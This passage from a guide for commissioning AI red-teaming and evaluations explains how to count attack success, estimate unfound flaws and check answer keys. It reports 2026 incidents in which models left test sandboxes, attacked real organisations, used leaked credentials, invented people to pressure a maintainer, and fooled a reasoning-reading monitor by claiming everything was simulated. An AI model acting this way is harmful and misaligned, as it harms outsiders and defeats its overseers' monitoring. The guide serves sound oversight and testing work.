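Short deadlines have a similar effect. Feffer and colleagues found that testers with little time kept returning to the kinds of harm that were easiest to produce and left harder ones untested. Paying testers per finding would probably make this worse. The buyer can instead set aside time for each area of risk and require the report to list the areas that nobody tested. The buyer should also put in writing who may stop the test and for what reasons, which should include danger to outside systems but not embarrassment.

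### Counting successes

Red teams often summarise their results as an attack success rate, the share of attacks that worked. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show that this number means little unless the buyer knows how the team counted. They re-examined a study that reported success rates of 89% and 31% for two ways of jailbreaking a model. The first method had up to 392 tries at each harmful request and counted as successful if the best answer complied, while the second had one try. If a single try works 1% of the time, 392 independent tries will produce at least one success 98% of the time.

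Chouldechova and colleagues also asked an older model, Llama 2, the same harmful questions 50 times each without any jailbreak, at a setting that made its answers more random. It complied at least once with 83% of them. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreaking methods scored 88% on that model, though with a different judge. A red team that reports 83% may therefore have found a clever attack, or may just have repeated its questions many times. The brief should set the number of tries per question and request the result of each one, because a single percentage doesn't show either.

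Some of the prompts a red team uses may be harmless. One set that researchers used to test for forbidden behavior included a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that only one of the ten prompts in its political category clearly broke OpenAI's policy. A model that answered the other nine would look dangerous in the test results. Someone who knows the company's policy should read the prompts before testing starts. Reading a few hundred takes perhaps a day.

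Automated scoring adds its own errors. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes a tool that reported many successful jailbreaks, most of which were refusals that quoted the harmful phrase. It estimates that simple scorers like this flag about 90% of real successes and 30% of harmless answers. Suppose 50 of 1,000 attacks really work. The scorer will flag 45 of those and 285 of the other 950, so only about one in seven of its 330 "successes" is real.

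A scorer's mistakes can also make two equally vulnerable models look different. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, half of all attacks succeed against each of two models, and the scorer is right 80% of the time on both. The measured success rates are still 46% for one model and 60% for the other, because the scorer makes different kinds of mistakes on each. Before comparing models, the buyer should have a person grade a sample of answers from each one, including some that the scorer marked as harmless.

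### What a result of zero supports

Claude Code is Anthropic's programming agent. In its auto mode, an automated check approves or blocks the agent's actions, so the user doesn't have to approve each one. Before making auto mode the default for most subscribers in August 2026, Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to attack it with prompt injections. The firm used 72 scenarios that it kept from Anthropic and ran each one ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models.

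As with a sample of labels that contains no mistakes, the true rate could still be above zero. If 1% of such scenarios worked, a test of 72 would find nothing almost half the time. The usual way to express this uncertainty is a 95% upper bound, the success rate at which a result of zero would occur only one time in 20. For n independent trials, it is the value of p that solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

which is roughly 3 divided by n. For 72 scenarios the bound is about 4%. If all 720 runs count as independent, it is about 0.4%.

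The smaller figure is hard to justify because all ten runs of a scenario use the same trick, and a model that resists it once will probably resist it again. If the ten runs always came out the same way, 720 runs would contain no more information than 72. The buyer can check how far this is true by looking at a system that did worse. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in a similar mode of OpenAI's own agent, failed in 42 of 720 attempts (5.83%). If those 42 failures came from five scenarios, the runs were far from independent, but if they came from 40, the buyer could reasonably use a bound closer to 0.4%. Even then, an attacker who could make a hundred independent attempts, each with a 0.4% chance of success, would have about a one in three chance of succeeding at least once.

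Neither bound covers attacks unlike the ones in the sample. Trajectory Labs tuned its attacks on an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, whereas a real attacker can tune them on the model people are using. The Decoder reported that attacks on Opus 5, one of the three Claude models Trajectory Labs tested, also failed in all 129 browser scenarios with auto mode on. But it reported that in a different test, by the security firm Gray Swan, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts.

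The test also shows little about what auto mode contributed. Without such a check, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so auto mode had almost nothing left to catch. To measure the check's effect, a buyer would need attacks that regularly succeed against the model without it.

Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about the security of AI agents, responded the next day that he wanted more independent confirmation and doubted that auto mode could stop every kind of attack. An outside researcher later hijacked Claude Code, according to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*. The researcher said Anthropic replied that auto mode relies on "a best-effort classifier, not a security guarantee." The test result is compatible with that reply, since it supports the claim that fewer than about 4% of scenarios like these 72 would have worked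 on the versions tested that July. A buyer's staff should be able to stop anyone from restating this as "no attack works."

### Estimating the flaws nobody found

When a red team finds flaws, the buyer can use a second team to estimate how many remain. Ecologists use the same method to estimate fish populations. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back, and see how many marked ones turn up in the next catch.

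Suppose two teams separately test the email assistant. The first finds 40 flaws and the second finds 30, of which 12 are the same. The second team therefore found 12 of the first team's 40 flaws, or 30%. If it also found 30% of all the flaws, its 30 findings imply a total of 100:

total ≈ (40 × 30) / 12 = 100

Together the teams found 58 different flaws (40 + 30 − 12), so about 42 remain unseen. This figure is rough because, with 100 flaws in all, chance could easily make the overlap anything from 8 to 16, which would give estimates of the total from 150 down to 75.

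Someone also has to decide which findings describe the same flaw. One team might report that the assistant forwarded a bank statement to a stranger, and the other that it sent out a medical letter. If both attacks worked because the assistant never checks new addresses, they exploited the same flaw. A reviewer who doesn't know how the assistant works may count two. If the reviewer misses four of the 12 duplicates, the overlap falls to 8 and the estimate of total flaws rises to 150. The buyer would also think that the teams had found 62 flaws instead of 58, and that 88 remained.

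The formula can also underestimate the number of flaws, which is the more dangerous error. It assumes that each team is as likely to find a flaw the other missed as one the other found. Teams that have the same training and use the same published attacks will find the same flaws. If 24 of their findings overlapped, the formula would give an estimate of 50 flaws in total, with only four unseen, even if dozens remained that neither team had thought to look for. Some overlap of this kind is unavoidable because some flaws are easier to find, so the estimate is usually best treated as a minimum.

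The buyer can reduce the problem by choosing teams with different backgrounds, such as a security firm and a group of fraud investigators, and keeping them apart until both have reported. One person told Ren and colleagues that red-teamers who know how the developers trained a model tend to look for bugs along those lines and become less creative. An in-house team is therefore useful as the second team only if it has not spent months working with the developers. Both teams need the same brief. If one tests the calendar and the other the address book, they will find few of the same flaws and the estimate will be far too high.

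The method suits a product with a limited number of functions. It makes less sense for a general chatbot, because nobody can say how many separate flaws a chatbot has. For a chatbot, a second team is useful mainly for the new problems it finds.

### Planting flaws

A buyer can also put known flaws into a copy of the product and see how many the red team finds. In the email assistant, an engineer might switch off the check on attachments, or let the assistant obey instructions in a calendar invitation. If the team finds 12 of 20 planted flaws, it has probably found about 60% of the real ones, provided the real flaws are as hard to find as the planted ones. If it found 30 real flaws, there would then be about 50 in all. With only 20 planted flaws, though, the team's true detection rate could be anywhere from 36% to 81%.

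This check can reveal a blind spot that two similar teams share, because the buyer decides where to put the flaws. But engineers may plant only the kinds of flaws they can imagine, and those may be too easy to find. They should copy some flaws from past incidents and have a colleague who wasn't involved try to find them. They also have to keep the altered copy away from customers and tell the red team afterwards which findings were planted, so that nobody wastes time fixing them.

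The number of planted flaws matters if the red team relies on automated tools. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) tested how well language models find security flaws in files that contain a known number of them. Qwen2.5-72B found 91% of the flaws in files of C code with one flaw each, but only 39% in files with nine. The models tended to stop after finding a few. A buyer that planted one flaw in each part of its product could therefore greatly overestimate the share of flaws such a tool would find in a part with many.

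### Reproducing, fixing and retesting

When the report arrives, one of the buyer's engineers should use the transcript to repeat each serious attack on the same version of the system. This removes false alarms and often shows why the attack worked. The engineer should also not dismiss a real flaw too early. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests models, found two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and at first thought they were useless to an attacker. It then combined them with an attack on the model itself and got past the protections about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

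The buyer then has to fix the cause. If a hidden instruction made the email assistant forward a bank statement, blocking that exact wording would stop only that attack. Requiring the customer to confirm every new address would stop many others, but the product team may object to the extra step. Somebody needs the authority to decide, and several departments may have to do the work. The AI Security Institute's tests led to more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI responded to different reports by changing the product, correcting its policy enforcement or retraining the classifiers that look for misuse.

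Rerunning the original attacks is a poor test of a fix, because the engineers may have blocked only those. In a two-week pilot with Apollo Research, Anthropic received a set of successful attacks on auto mode and used them to strengthen it. Apollo then tested it with attacks Anthropic had never seen. The strengthened version caught about half of the attacks the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. Across both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

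Old attacks are still useful for checking that a later change hasn't brought a flaw back. In the system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports repeating jailbreaks from earlier testing periods and running new rounds of automated red-teaming. Doing both is wise because new attacks keep appearing. Penligent, a security vendor, writes in *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, its account of the GPT-5.6 system card, that the AI Security Institute found jailbreaks that worked across harmful cyber requests in every round before launch, and that OpenAI fixed the specific attacks the institute reported.

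The retest has to use the version that customers will get. The Institute took six hours to develop an attack that defeated GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards on every harmful request OpenAI supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but The Decoder reported that a configuration problem in the deployed version prevented the Institute from verifying the final setup. A buyer in that position doesn't know whether its changes worked. The contract should reserve time for a second retest in case a similar problem spoils the first.

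### What companies disclose

Outsiders usually see only part of this process. Feffer and colleagues found that only three of the six exercises they studied led to published examples of harmful behavior. All six had found problems, yet none led a company to withhold its model, and it was often hard to tell whether the fixes had worked. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found that system cards often mention outside testers only in general terms and give little detail about their methods.

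AI developers also differ in what they disclose. In a comparison from early 2026, VentureBeat reported that Anthropic published separate attack success rates for different parts of its products and showed how the rates changed between one attempt and 200. OpenAI published only benchmark scores for such attacks, and Google only relative improvements. In a later comparison, VentureBeat found that the red-teaming in Google's safety framework report did not cover prompt injection. A company choosing between these developers' models cannot simply compare the published numbers, and may have to commission the same test on each model.

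*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that developers publish which of the testers' recommendations they will adopt, explain why they reject any important ones, and report on their progress. It also calls for guarantees that developers cannot block publication. Four companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, have already let the evaluator METR publish a report on their models without their approval, though METR removed some supporting details without marking every omission.

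Severity ratings are especially hard to judge from outside. Anthropic disclosed that an outside testing partner had seen its model Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in the test environment to read files it was not supposed to reach. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity. To check that rating, a reader would need to know which files the model could read, what it did with them and whether anyone could have stopped it.

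## Supervising tests that run on someone else's systems

Red-teamers usually attack a product that the buyer runs. In a cyber evaluation, however, the model is the attacker, and its practice targets are often on machines that an outside firm has set up. The buyer therefore has to monitor which systems the model accesses as well as how well the firm measures it. In 2026, models entered real organisations' systems during tests for Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google, all of which used the same testing firm. Models also acted against real people in a test that the AI Security Institute (AISI) ran itself.

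The usual exercise is a "capture-the-flag" challenge, in which the model has to fetch a piece of information (the flag) from a fictional company's network. The model works inside a sandbox, which AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes as an isolated environment that limits the model's access to outside systems. The safeguards that stop ordinary customers from using the model for hacking would also block the exercise, so developers switch them off, which leaves the sandbox as the main protection for everyone else.

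### The open connection at Irregular

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a sealed test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then checked whether anything similar had happened in its own tests. Its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that the company began searching its records on Thursday, July 23, and stopped all cyber evaluations the same day. By Friday it had found three incidents, all involving the test environment of Irregular, a security firm that builds such evaluations for the leading labs. On Monday it notified Irregular and the three affected organisations. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed the incidents.

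The prompts had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were connected. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its fictional target, found a real company with the same name and got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package that 15 outside systems installed, and then used a security company's leaked credentials to enter that company's systems. An unreleased research model broke into a third organisation's application, concluded that the target was real and stopped. The earliest of these runs was in April, so nobody had noticed for about three months.

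Irregular told OpenAI on July 29 that its models were affected too. OpenAI (2026) reported on August 4 that a model had exploited a real website whose name matched that of a fictional target. Meta confirmed its own case that week. Irregular declined to answer when Martin asked whether other clients had the same problem (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). Google, the last to come forward, confirmed in mid-September that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems in May (Constantin, 2026, *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*). Irregular then said that all four companies' breaches were part of the same issue and that it had told the developers in late July.

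Anthropic says that it and Irregular could both have tested every route to the internet beforehand, watched the logs during the runs and reviewed more of the transcripts afterwards. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* focuses on the fictional company name. The firm's engineers normally check that such a name does not belong to a real business, but this time they missed a little-known domain. Irregular now wants to repeat the check before every run, because people register new domains all the time. It also wants to document each exercise's setup and assumptions with the customer. OpenAI did not name a particular check that it had missed, but announced a review of how it agrees with outside testers on scope, isolation, monitoring and stopping.

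Anthropic had people who could have checked Irregular's network, but apparently nobody had that job. That spring it had moved roughly 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy, and it was monitoring its own coding agents. Anthropic admits that this effort missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". The company generally ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts after the tests had finished.

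### A search that missed a set of files

Once Anthropic had a reason to look, it took about a day to find the three incidents among 141,006 runs. To publish quickly, it had used an AI agent for the search, which missed a set of transcripts from other runs with internet access. Staff discovered these in August while assembling files for METR's independent review of the incidents. They contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. Reading the original 141,006 transcripts more carefully would not have uncovered this incident. The search also needed someone who knew which tests the company had run and where it kept the records.

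Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. A first pass looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts (just under 2%), which Claude then reviewed. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

Testing whether a search finds known cases again is a useful check, much like planting flaws for a red team to find. But four cases is a small sample, and a search that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. The people who designed the scan also knew what those four looked like, so it could be worse at finding other kinds of incidents.

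METR can look at this independently. Its agreement with Anthropic covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information with it. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, and the two can extend it. Preparing for METR's review exposed the missing files before the review began. A buyer could get some of the same benefit by asking a colleague from another team to request all the records of a test and see whether anyone can produce them.

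### The September correction

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment, meaning their tendency to act as their developers intend. It reasoned that the models had mistaken the real systems for part of the exercise. In September, it said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude had written.

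To examine the Mythos 5 case, Anthropic staff showed separate copies of the model each piece of output from the run in isolation, and the copies judged that 79% of the pieces came from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in its written reasoning for only about 1% of its actions. Staff also edited the transcript to make the real internet more obvious. The model then acknowledged more often that it might cause harm, but continued at about the same rate. It mostly stopped when a line of text stated outright that a target was live on the public internet. Anthropic concluded that the model had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly.

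The research model also looked worse on closer examination. In July, Anthropic had taken some comfort that its newest model stopped by itself. When Anthropic reran that model from points in the same transcript, most of the new attempts continued the attack, so the original stop may have been luck. A customer that relied on the July account might have repaired the network and kept trusting newer models to recognise a real target.

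### Where the accounts differ

Irregular and Anthropic agree that the internet should not have been reachable in these tests. They differ on several details that affect what a customer should check.

| Question | Irregular | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| How many exercises were involved? | The issue came from a single scenario | The three incidents reported in July each had a different scenario |
| Why was the internet reachable? | Nobody had configured the isolation controls | The two companies misunderstood each other, and the setup was wrong |
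| What did the prompt say about the target? | It gave the target's name and internal addresses | It did not say which systems were in scope or limit where to look |
| What do the cases reveal about the models? | Nothing particularly notable | Biased reasoning and recklessness, worst in Mythos 5 |

The disagreement over the number of scenarios matters most. Irregular's statement fits the cases in which a fictional company shared its name with a real one, but it does not easily fit the Mythos 5 case, in which that coincidence played no part. The most likely explanation is that several exercises shared the open connection and Irregular was mainly describing the one that affected several customers. Irregular could withdraw a single faulty scenario, but if the fault lay in a shared network setup, every exercise that used the setup needed checking. A customer should therefore have asked for a list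 of those exercises, with dates.

Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, said that a setup error had given the tests internet access and that the firm had corrected it the same day, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access*. He presumably meant the day the firm learned of the error, since the affected runs go back to January.

The two accounts of the prompt are compatible, because a prompt can tell a model where its target is without forbidding it to attack anything else. Irregular makes a fair point that most leading models could have broken into the poorly protected website it was mainly discussing, but Anthropic's tests concerned what the models did once they had evidence that a target was real.

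Constantin argues that the single misconfigured environment was a problem of managing suppliers rather than of four labs losing control of their models. That is right about the open connection, which affected all four companies because they depended on the same firm. But a network fault does not explain why Opus 4.7 kept going after recognising a real company.

Irregular has promised a white paper on running such tests safely, and OpenAI expects to take part. Irregular thinks a test sometimes needs controlled internet access, because real attackers have internet access. A buyer should form its own view on this before the paper is published.

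### AISI's own incident

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test that compared a new practice network with an existing one, using seven models and 122 runs. AISI deliberately gave the models internet access so they could download tools, as a human attacker would. In 10 of the runs, the models took a total of 19 actions that AISI had not sanctioned. Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in a single run. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 invented several people to pressure the maintainer of an open-source project into accepting harmful code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

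The unsanctioned actions began on Saturday, July 25. On Tuesday morning, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving one of the test systems. The evaluation team started reading the transcripts within minutes, and AISI had ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. By comparison, the problem at Irregular went unnoticed for about six months, counting from the January incident.

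Expert staff probably shortened AISI's incident, but AISI had other advantages. It ran the test on its own systems, so its security team could see the traffic. Anthropic had transcripts, but the faulty environment belonged to Irregular. AISI was also somewhat lucky that the model sent data through a kind of anonymity network that security teams watch for. A model that used an ordinary connection might have continued for longer.

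The same expertise did not prevent the incident. AISI had published its sandboxing toolkit a year earlier, and on July 21, four days before the incident began, it reported finding models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. It already used fine-grained network controls in its other tests. It had judged open internet access acceptable in cyber tests when models were weaker, and it says it did not revisit that decision quickly enough. AISI had the knowledge but had not applied it to this test, much like the problem Cohen and Levinthal described.

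AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations for about two months. Before resuming most of the work, it restricted internet access, added live monitoring and changed how it designs tests, with support from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that open internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests.

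### The arithmetic of rare events

A buyer that cannot watch a test can read some of the transcripts afterwards, which works when bad runs are common. A random sample of 11 of AISI's 43 Mythos 5 transcripts would have had a 95% chance of including at least one of the nine bad runs.

Anthropic's July figures are very different. Six bad runs among 141,006 is about one in 23,500, which is consistent with Irregular's estimate of fewer than one in 10,000 for its advanced simulations. If reviewers read a random share f of the transcripts, they miss each bad run with probability 1 − f, and all six with probability (1 − f)⁶. To have a 95% chance of including at least one, they need

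(1 − f)⁶ = 0.05, so f = 1 − 0.05^(1/6) ≈ 0.39

or some 55,000 transcripts. Even then, they would probably not find all three incidents, because two of the incidents consisted of a single run each.

| Share read | Transcripts | Chance of including a bad run | Chance of including all three incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,410 | 6% | Almost none |
| 10% | 14,101 | 47% | 0.3% |
| 39% | about 55,000 | 95% | 13% |
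| 80% | about 113,000 | over 99.9% | 64% |

Reading 55,000 transcripts at five minutes each would take one person about 4,600 hours, or more than two years of full-time work. Five minutes is optimistic, since the affected runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours. A reader who overlooks half of the bad runs would need to read about 111,000 transcripts for the same 95% chance of catching one.

The cause was much easier to find than the damage, because every run on the faulty setup had an open connection, even when the model never used it. An engineer could have found this within minutes by trying to contact an outside server from one of the practice machines. If testers change the settings between runs, a program can repeat the check before each run and block the exercise if the connection is open.

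But the check has to cover every route to the internet. Mythos 5 got there with credentials it found inside the exercise, so a test from its starting machine might have found nothing wrong. Someone who knows the exercise has to list every machine and account the model might gain access to, then test each one.

### What to arrange before a run

After the incidents, Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models. It resumed them with practices that it asks every organisation testing such models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow. AISI and the Australian government have since drawn up similar measures. The table combines their main points and adds who should judge each one for the buyer.

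| Practice | To settle before the run | Skill needed on the buyer's side |
|---|---|---|
| Verified isolation | Evidence that no machine or account in the exercise can reach anything outside it | A network security engineer who can repeat the check |
| Written scope | Targets, permitted actions and limits, written as instructions | An evaluation scientist who can compare the prompt with the real network |
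| Solvable tasks | A complete solution by the intended route, on the final setup | A security specialist who can solve the exercise or follow the solution |
| Live monitoring | An alarm for anything outside the scope, and someone to answer it | An analyst used to reading the transcripts of AI agents |
| Power to stop | Named people available at all hours, and a rehearsed shutdown | An on-call engineer who needs nobody's permission |
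| Agreed notification | Deadlines, contacts and the evidence to keep | An incident manager who understands the technical facts, with a lawyer |

One person may have several of these skills, and the buyer needs them only for tests that could affect outsiders. The checks also take time. Irregular says it typically has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations. A buyer that sets such a deadline should expect the tester to reuse old settings, and should do the checks before the testing period begins.

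The test environment should be isolated by default. Anthropic wants the sandbox to have no outside connection except the one to the model, and asks testers to have the model look for ways out, under close supervision, before the real test begins. When a test needs the internet, someone should write down what the model needs it for. If the purpose is to download tools, an engineer can often provide copies or allow only certain sites. Restricting access could make the test less realistic, and a model that cannot look things up may seem weaker than it is. The evaluation scientist and the security engineer therefore need to decide together how much access to allow, and to revisit that decision for each new model.

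Better models still need these controls. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 case, Anthropic's newer models took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Rates from simulations may not carry over to real systems, but AISI (2026) concludes that a test environment has to prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

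A written scope is more useful when it gives the model an instruction than when it describes the setup. The description "You do not have internet access" was false in Irregular's tests. The instruction "You should not access the internet" still applies if someone has misconfigured the network. AISI's prompt named some systems as out of scope, according to OpenAI, but did not explain how the models could use the internet.

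Even a clear instruction can lose its effect during a long run. Anthropic inserted a reminder of the scope at several points in the transcript of the Mythos 5 run, which had almost 1,900 actions. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier. The Australian guidance *Securing AI testing environments* (November 2026) warns against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. The scope should still be written carefully, because the people and programs monitoring the test need it to identify violations.

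Impossible tasks encourage models to go outside the test's scope. Opus 4.7 and the research model turned to real companies after struggling to reach their fictional targets. In some of AISI's runs, a mistake in the prompt led the model to conclude that there was no solution within the rules. The buyer should ask the tester to demonstrate the intended solution on the final setup, since a target that worked earlier may have gone offline. The buyer should also confirm that the model can give up and end the run, which the early version of Opus 4.6 apparently could not. These steps won't remove the risk, because some of AISI's models exceeded their scope even when they had everything they needed.

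Live monitoring is difficult in a hacking test because nearly everything looks suspicious. Anthropic's standard cyber safeguards would have flagged more than 40% of the turns in each of the three transcripts the company examined, many of them before the model had left the exercise, which is too often to be useful. Checking where the model is connecting works better than checking whether it is attacking something. In a sealed exercise, any contact with an outside address is a reason to stop the run. Mythos 5 first reached the internet at about its 30th action and published the harmful package at around its 1,400th, so a monitor that ended the run at first contact would have prevented the damage.

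One of Anthropic's monitors, which read the model's reasoning as well as its actions, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because the model kept writing that everything was simulated. When staff removed the reasoning and showed the monitor only the actions and their results, it flagged about half. But the same monitor would probably have caught the research model only because that model wrote down the harm it had done. A buyer should therefore have the monitor check each run both with and without the reasoning.

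The analyst who handles the alarms also has to be sceptical of a model's explanations. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes a replication of AISI's test in simulation. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results, and the paper advises evaluators to count such behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

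Somebody must be able to act on an alarm at any hour, because a 34-hour run will continue through at least one night, and AISI's incident began on a weekend. Testers normally use the model through the lab's servers, so the lab can cut off their access. The shutdown also has to cover anything the model has left running outside and any credentials it has obtained, so the Australian guidance recommends short-lived credentials and rehearsals. If the tester is supposed to be independent, the lab should have to record why it stopped a test.

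Notification was slow in several of these cases. Anthropic identified its incidents on a Friday and told Irregular and the victims on Monday. Irregular told OpenAI two days later. AISI contained its incident on July 28, but OpenAI says it learned of it only on August 3, the day before both published. Investigators need time to establish the facts, but a company whose database a model has entered needs to change its passwords immediately. The contract can require a first warning to victims within a few hours and a full account within several days. It should also allow the tester to warn its other customers about a shared fault without revealing whose test exposed it, and require the tester to keep the transcripts and network logs until everyone affected has finished investigating.

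## Checking that an evaluation result means what it says

A test can run without incident and still produce a misleading score. The score depends on the questions and their answer key, the grader, how hard the testers tried to bring out the model's ability, whether the model had seen the questions before, and whether it behaved differently because it recognised a test. A buyer should check these in roughly that order, since a wrong answer key spoils every later calculation, and then ask whether the score helps with the decision at all. These checks require someone who can read the questions, the transcripts and the grading program, which takes more expertise than comparing the score with last year's.

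### Wrong answers in the key

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) presents 2,500 very difficult questions from many academic subjects. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, found some of the questions puzzling and checked the ones on biology and chemistry. It used human experts and its own software, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. FutureHouse concluded that peer-reviewed research directly contradicted the answers to about 29% (±3.7 percentage points) of the text-only questions in those subjects.

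One question was how long a single-dose ampoule remains usable after opening in a sterile environment, and the answer key gave one hour. FutureHouse read the American pharmacy standard and concluded that the one-hour limit applies only to vials, and an independent expert agreed that an ampoule is for immediate use. FutureHouse suspected that the error came from an easily misread slide presentation. A layperson checking the answer might find the same slides and accept the key's answer.

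The way the exam's makers chose questions probably made this worse. They rejected any question that leading models could already answer, which keeps a test hard but also raises the share of questions with wrong answer keys. Suppose writers submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong keys. The models correctly answer 80% of the 950 sound questions, so 190 remain. If the models never match a wrong key, all 50 faulty questions remain too. The share with wrong keys rises from 5% of the submissions to 21% of the finished exam (50 of 240). Expert reviewers could have removed such questions, but the makers did not require reviewers to verify an answer's full reasoning if that would take more than five minutes.

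After FutureHouse published its finding, Phan and colleagues did their own check of biology, chemistry and health questions and found that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. On the health questions, the figure would have been 25% if one expert's objection had been enough to flag a question. Much of the gap between the two estimates may therefore come from how many experts had to object. FutureHouse has since released a smaller set of biology and chemistry questions validated by people and software, and the exam's makers have released HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions. A buyer that receives a score on "Humanity's Last Exam" should ask which version the evaluator used.

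A buyer can check a test's answer key by having a specialist spend an hour on each of 50 randomly chosen questions. If 10 of the 50 answers in the key are wrong, the error rate for the whole test is probably between 11% and 33%, which is precise enough to show that the test has a problem. To find as many errors as possible, the specialist should instead start with questions where several strong models give the same answer and it differs from the key. The error rate among those questions can't be used to estimate the overall rate, because they were chosen for being likely to have errors.

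### What a wrong key does to a score

Suppose a model scores 70% on a test of 100 questions, and the answer key is wrong on 10 of them. If the model never matches a wrong answer in the key, it earned all 70 points on the other 90 questions, so its real score is 70/90, or about 78%.

A model can also match a wrong key, either because it saw the key during training or because it makes the same mistake as the person who wrote the question. If *e* is the share of wrong keys, *m* the share of those that the model matches, and *s* the reported score, its accuracy on the sound questions is

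a = (s − em) / (1 − e)

If a model scores 70% on a test where 10% of the answer keys are wrong, its accuracy on the correctly keyed questions is 78% if it matches none of the wrong keys and 67% if it matches them all. Wrong keys can therefore cause two models to be ranked in the wrong order.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the 90 sound questions | 70 | 67 |
| Matches on the 10 wrong keys | 0 | 5 |
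| Reported score | 70% | 72% |
| Score on the sound questions | 77.8% | 74.4% |

A company that chose B for its two-point lead would get the weaker model.

Wrong keys also hide differences between very good models. If two models score 88% and 89% and neither matches a wrong key, the first missed two of the 90 sound questions and the second missed one. The first therefore makes twice as many mistakes, although the scores make the two seem almost equally reliable. To find this out, the buyer needs the result for every question and someone who can decide which keys to throw out before seeing which model benefits.

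### Graders that fail correct work

Programming benchmarks usually have no answer key, because people can solve the same problem in many ways. SWE-bench Verified gives a model a problem report from an open-source project and the code from before the problem was fixed. The model writes a fix, and hidden tests check whether it works. To create this set in 2024, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500.

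That review missed many faults. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, examined the output of the five top-ranked systems, found 85 tasks that none of them had solved, and identified some remaining faults in the set. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a fuller check that OpenAI made later. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, and another team checked every problem they reported. OpenAI concluded that 59.4% of the 138 tasks, or about 82, had serious faults.

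In one task, a program that draws diagrams of code was supposed to use "type hints," which are notes that state what kind of data each part of the code expects. The hidden tests tried to import a function called get_annotation, a name the task never mentioned, so a model could do what the task asked and still fail because it had picked another name. Another task described only one of three faults that the original programmers had fixed together, but the tests checked all three. In either case, a reader who can't program would see only that the model failed.

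The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited, which it chose because a model often failed them. The 82 faulty tasks are about 16% of the full test's 500. The audit was also better at finding tasks with overly strict tests than tasks with overly lenient ones, because a model would rarely fail a task that wrongly accepts bad work.

OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, and then audited that one as well. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how a program screened all 731 public tasks and flagged 286. AI agents examined the flagged tasks repeatedly, and a researcher made the final judgement that 200 were broken. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task, forming their own opinions before seeing the program's analysis, and found 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the test was broken and withdrew its recommendation.

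Five reviews of each of the 286 tasks make 1,430 reviews. At half an hour each, they would take one engineer 715 hours, or more than four months of full-time work. Without the screening program, the engineers would have had to do 3,655 reviews. But they did not review the 445 tasks that the program passed, so the true number of broken tasks could be higher. A buyer that copies this method should also have engineers review a random sample of the passed tasks.

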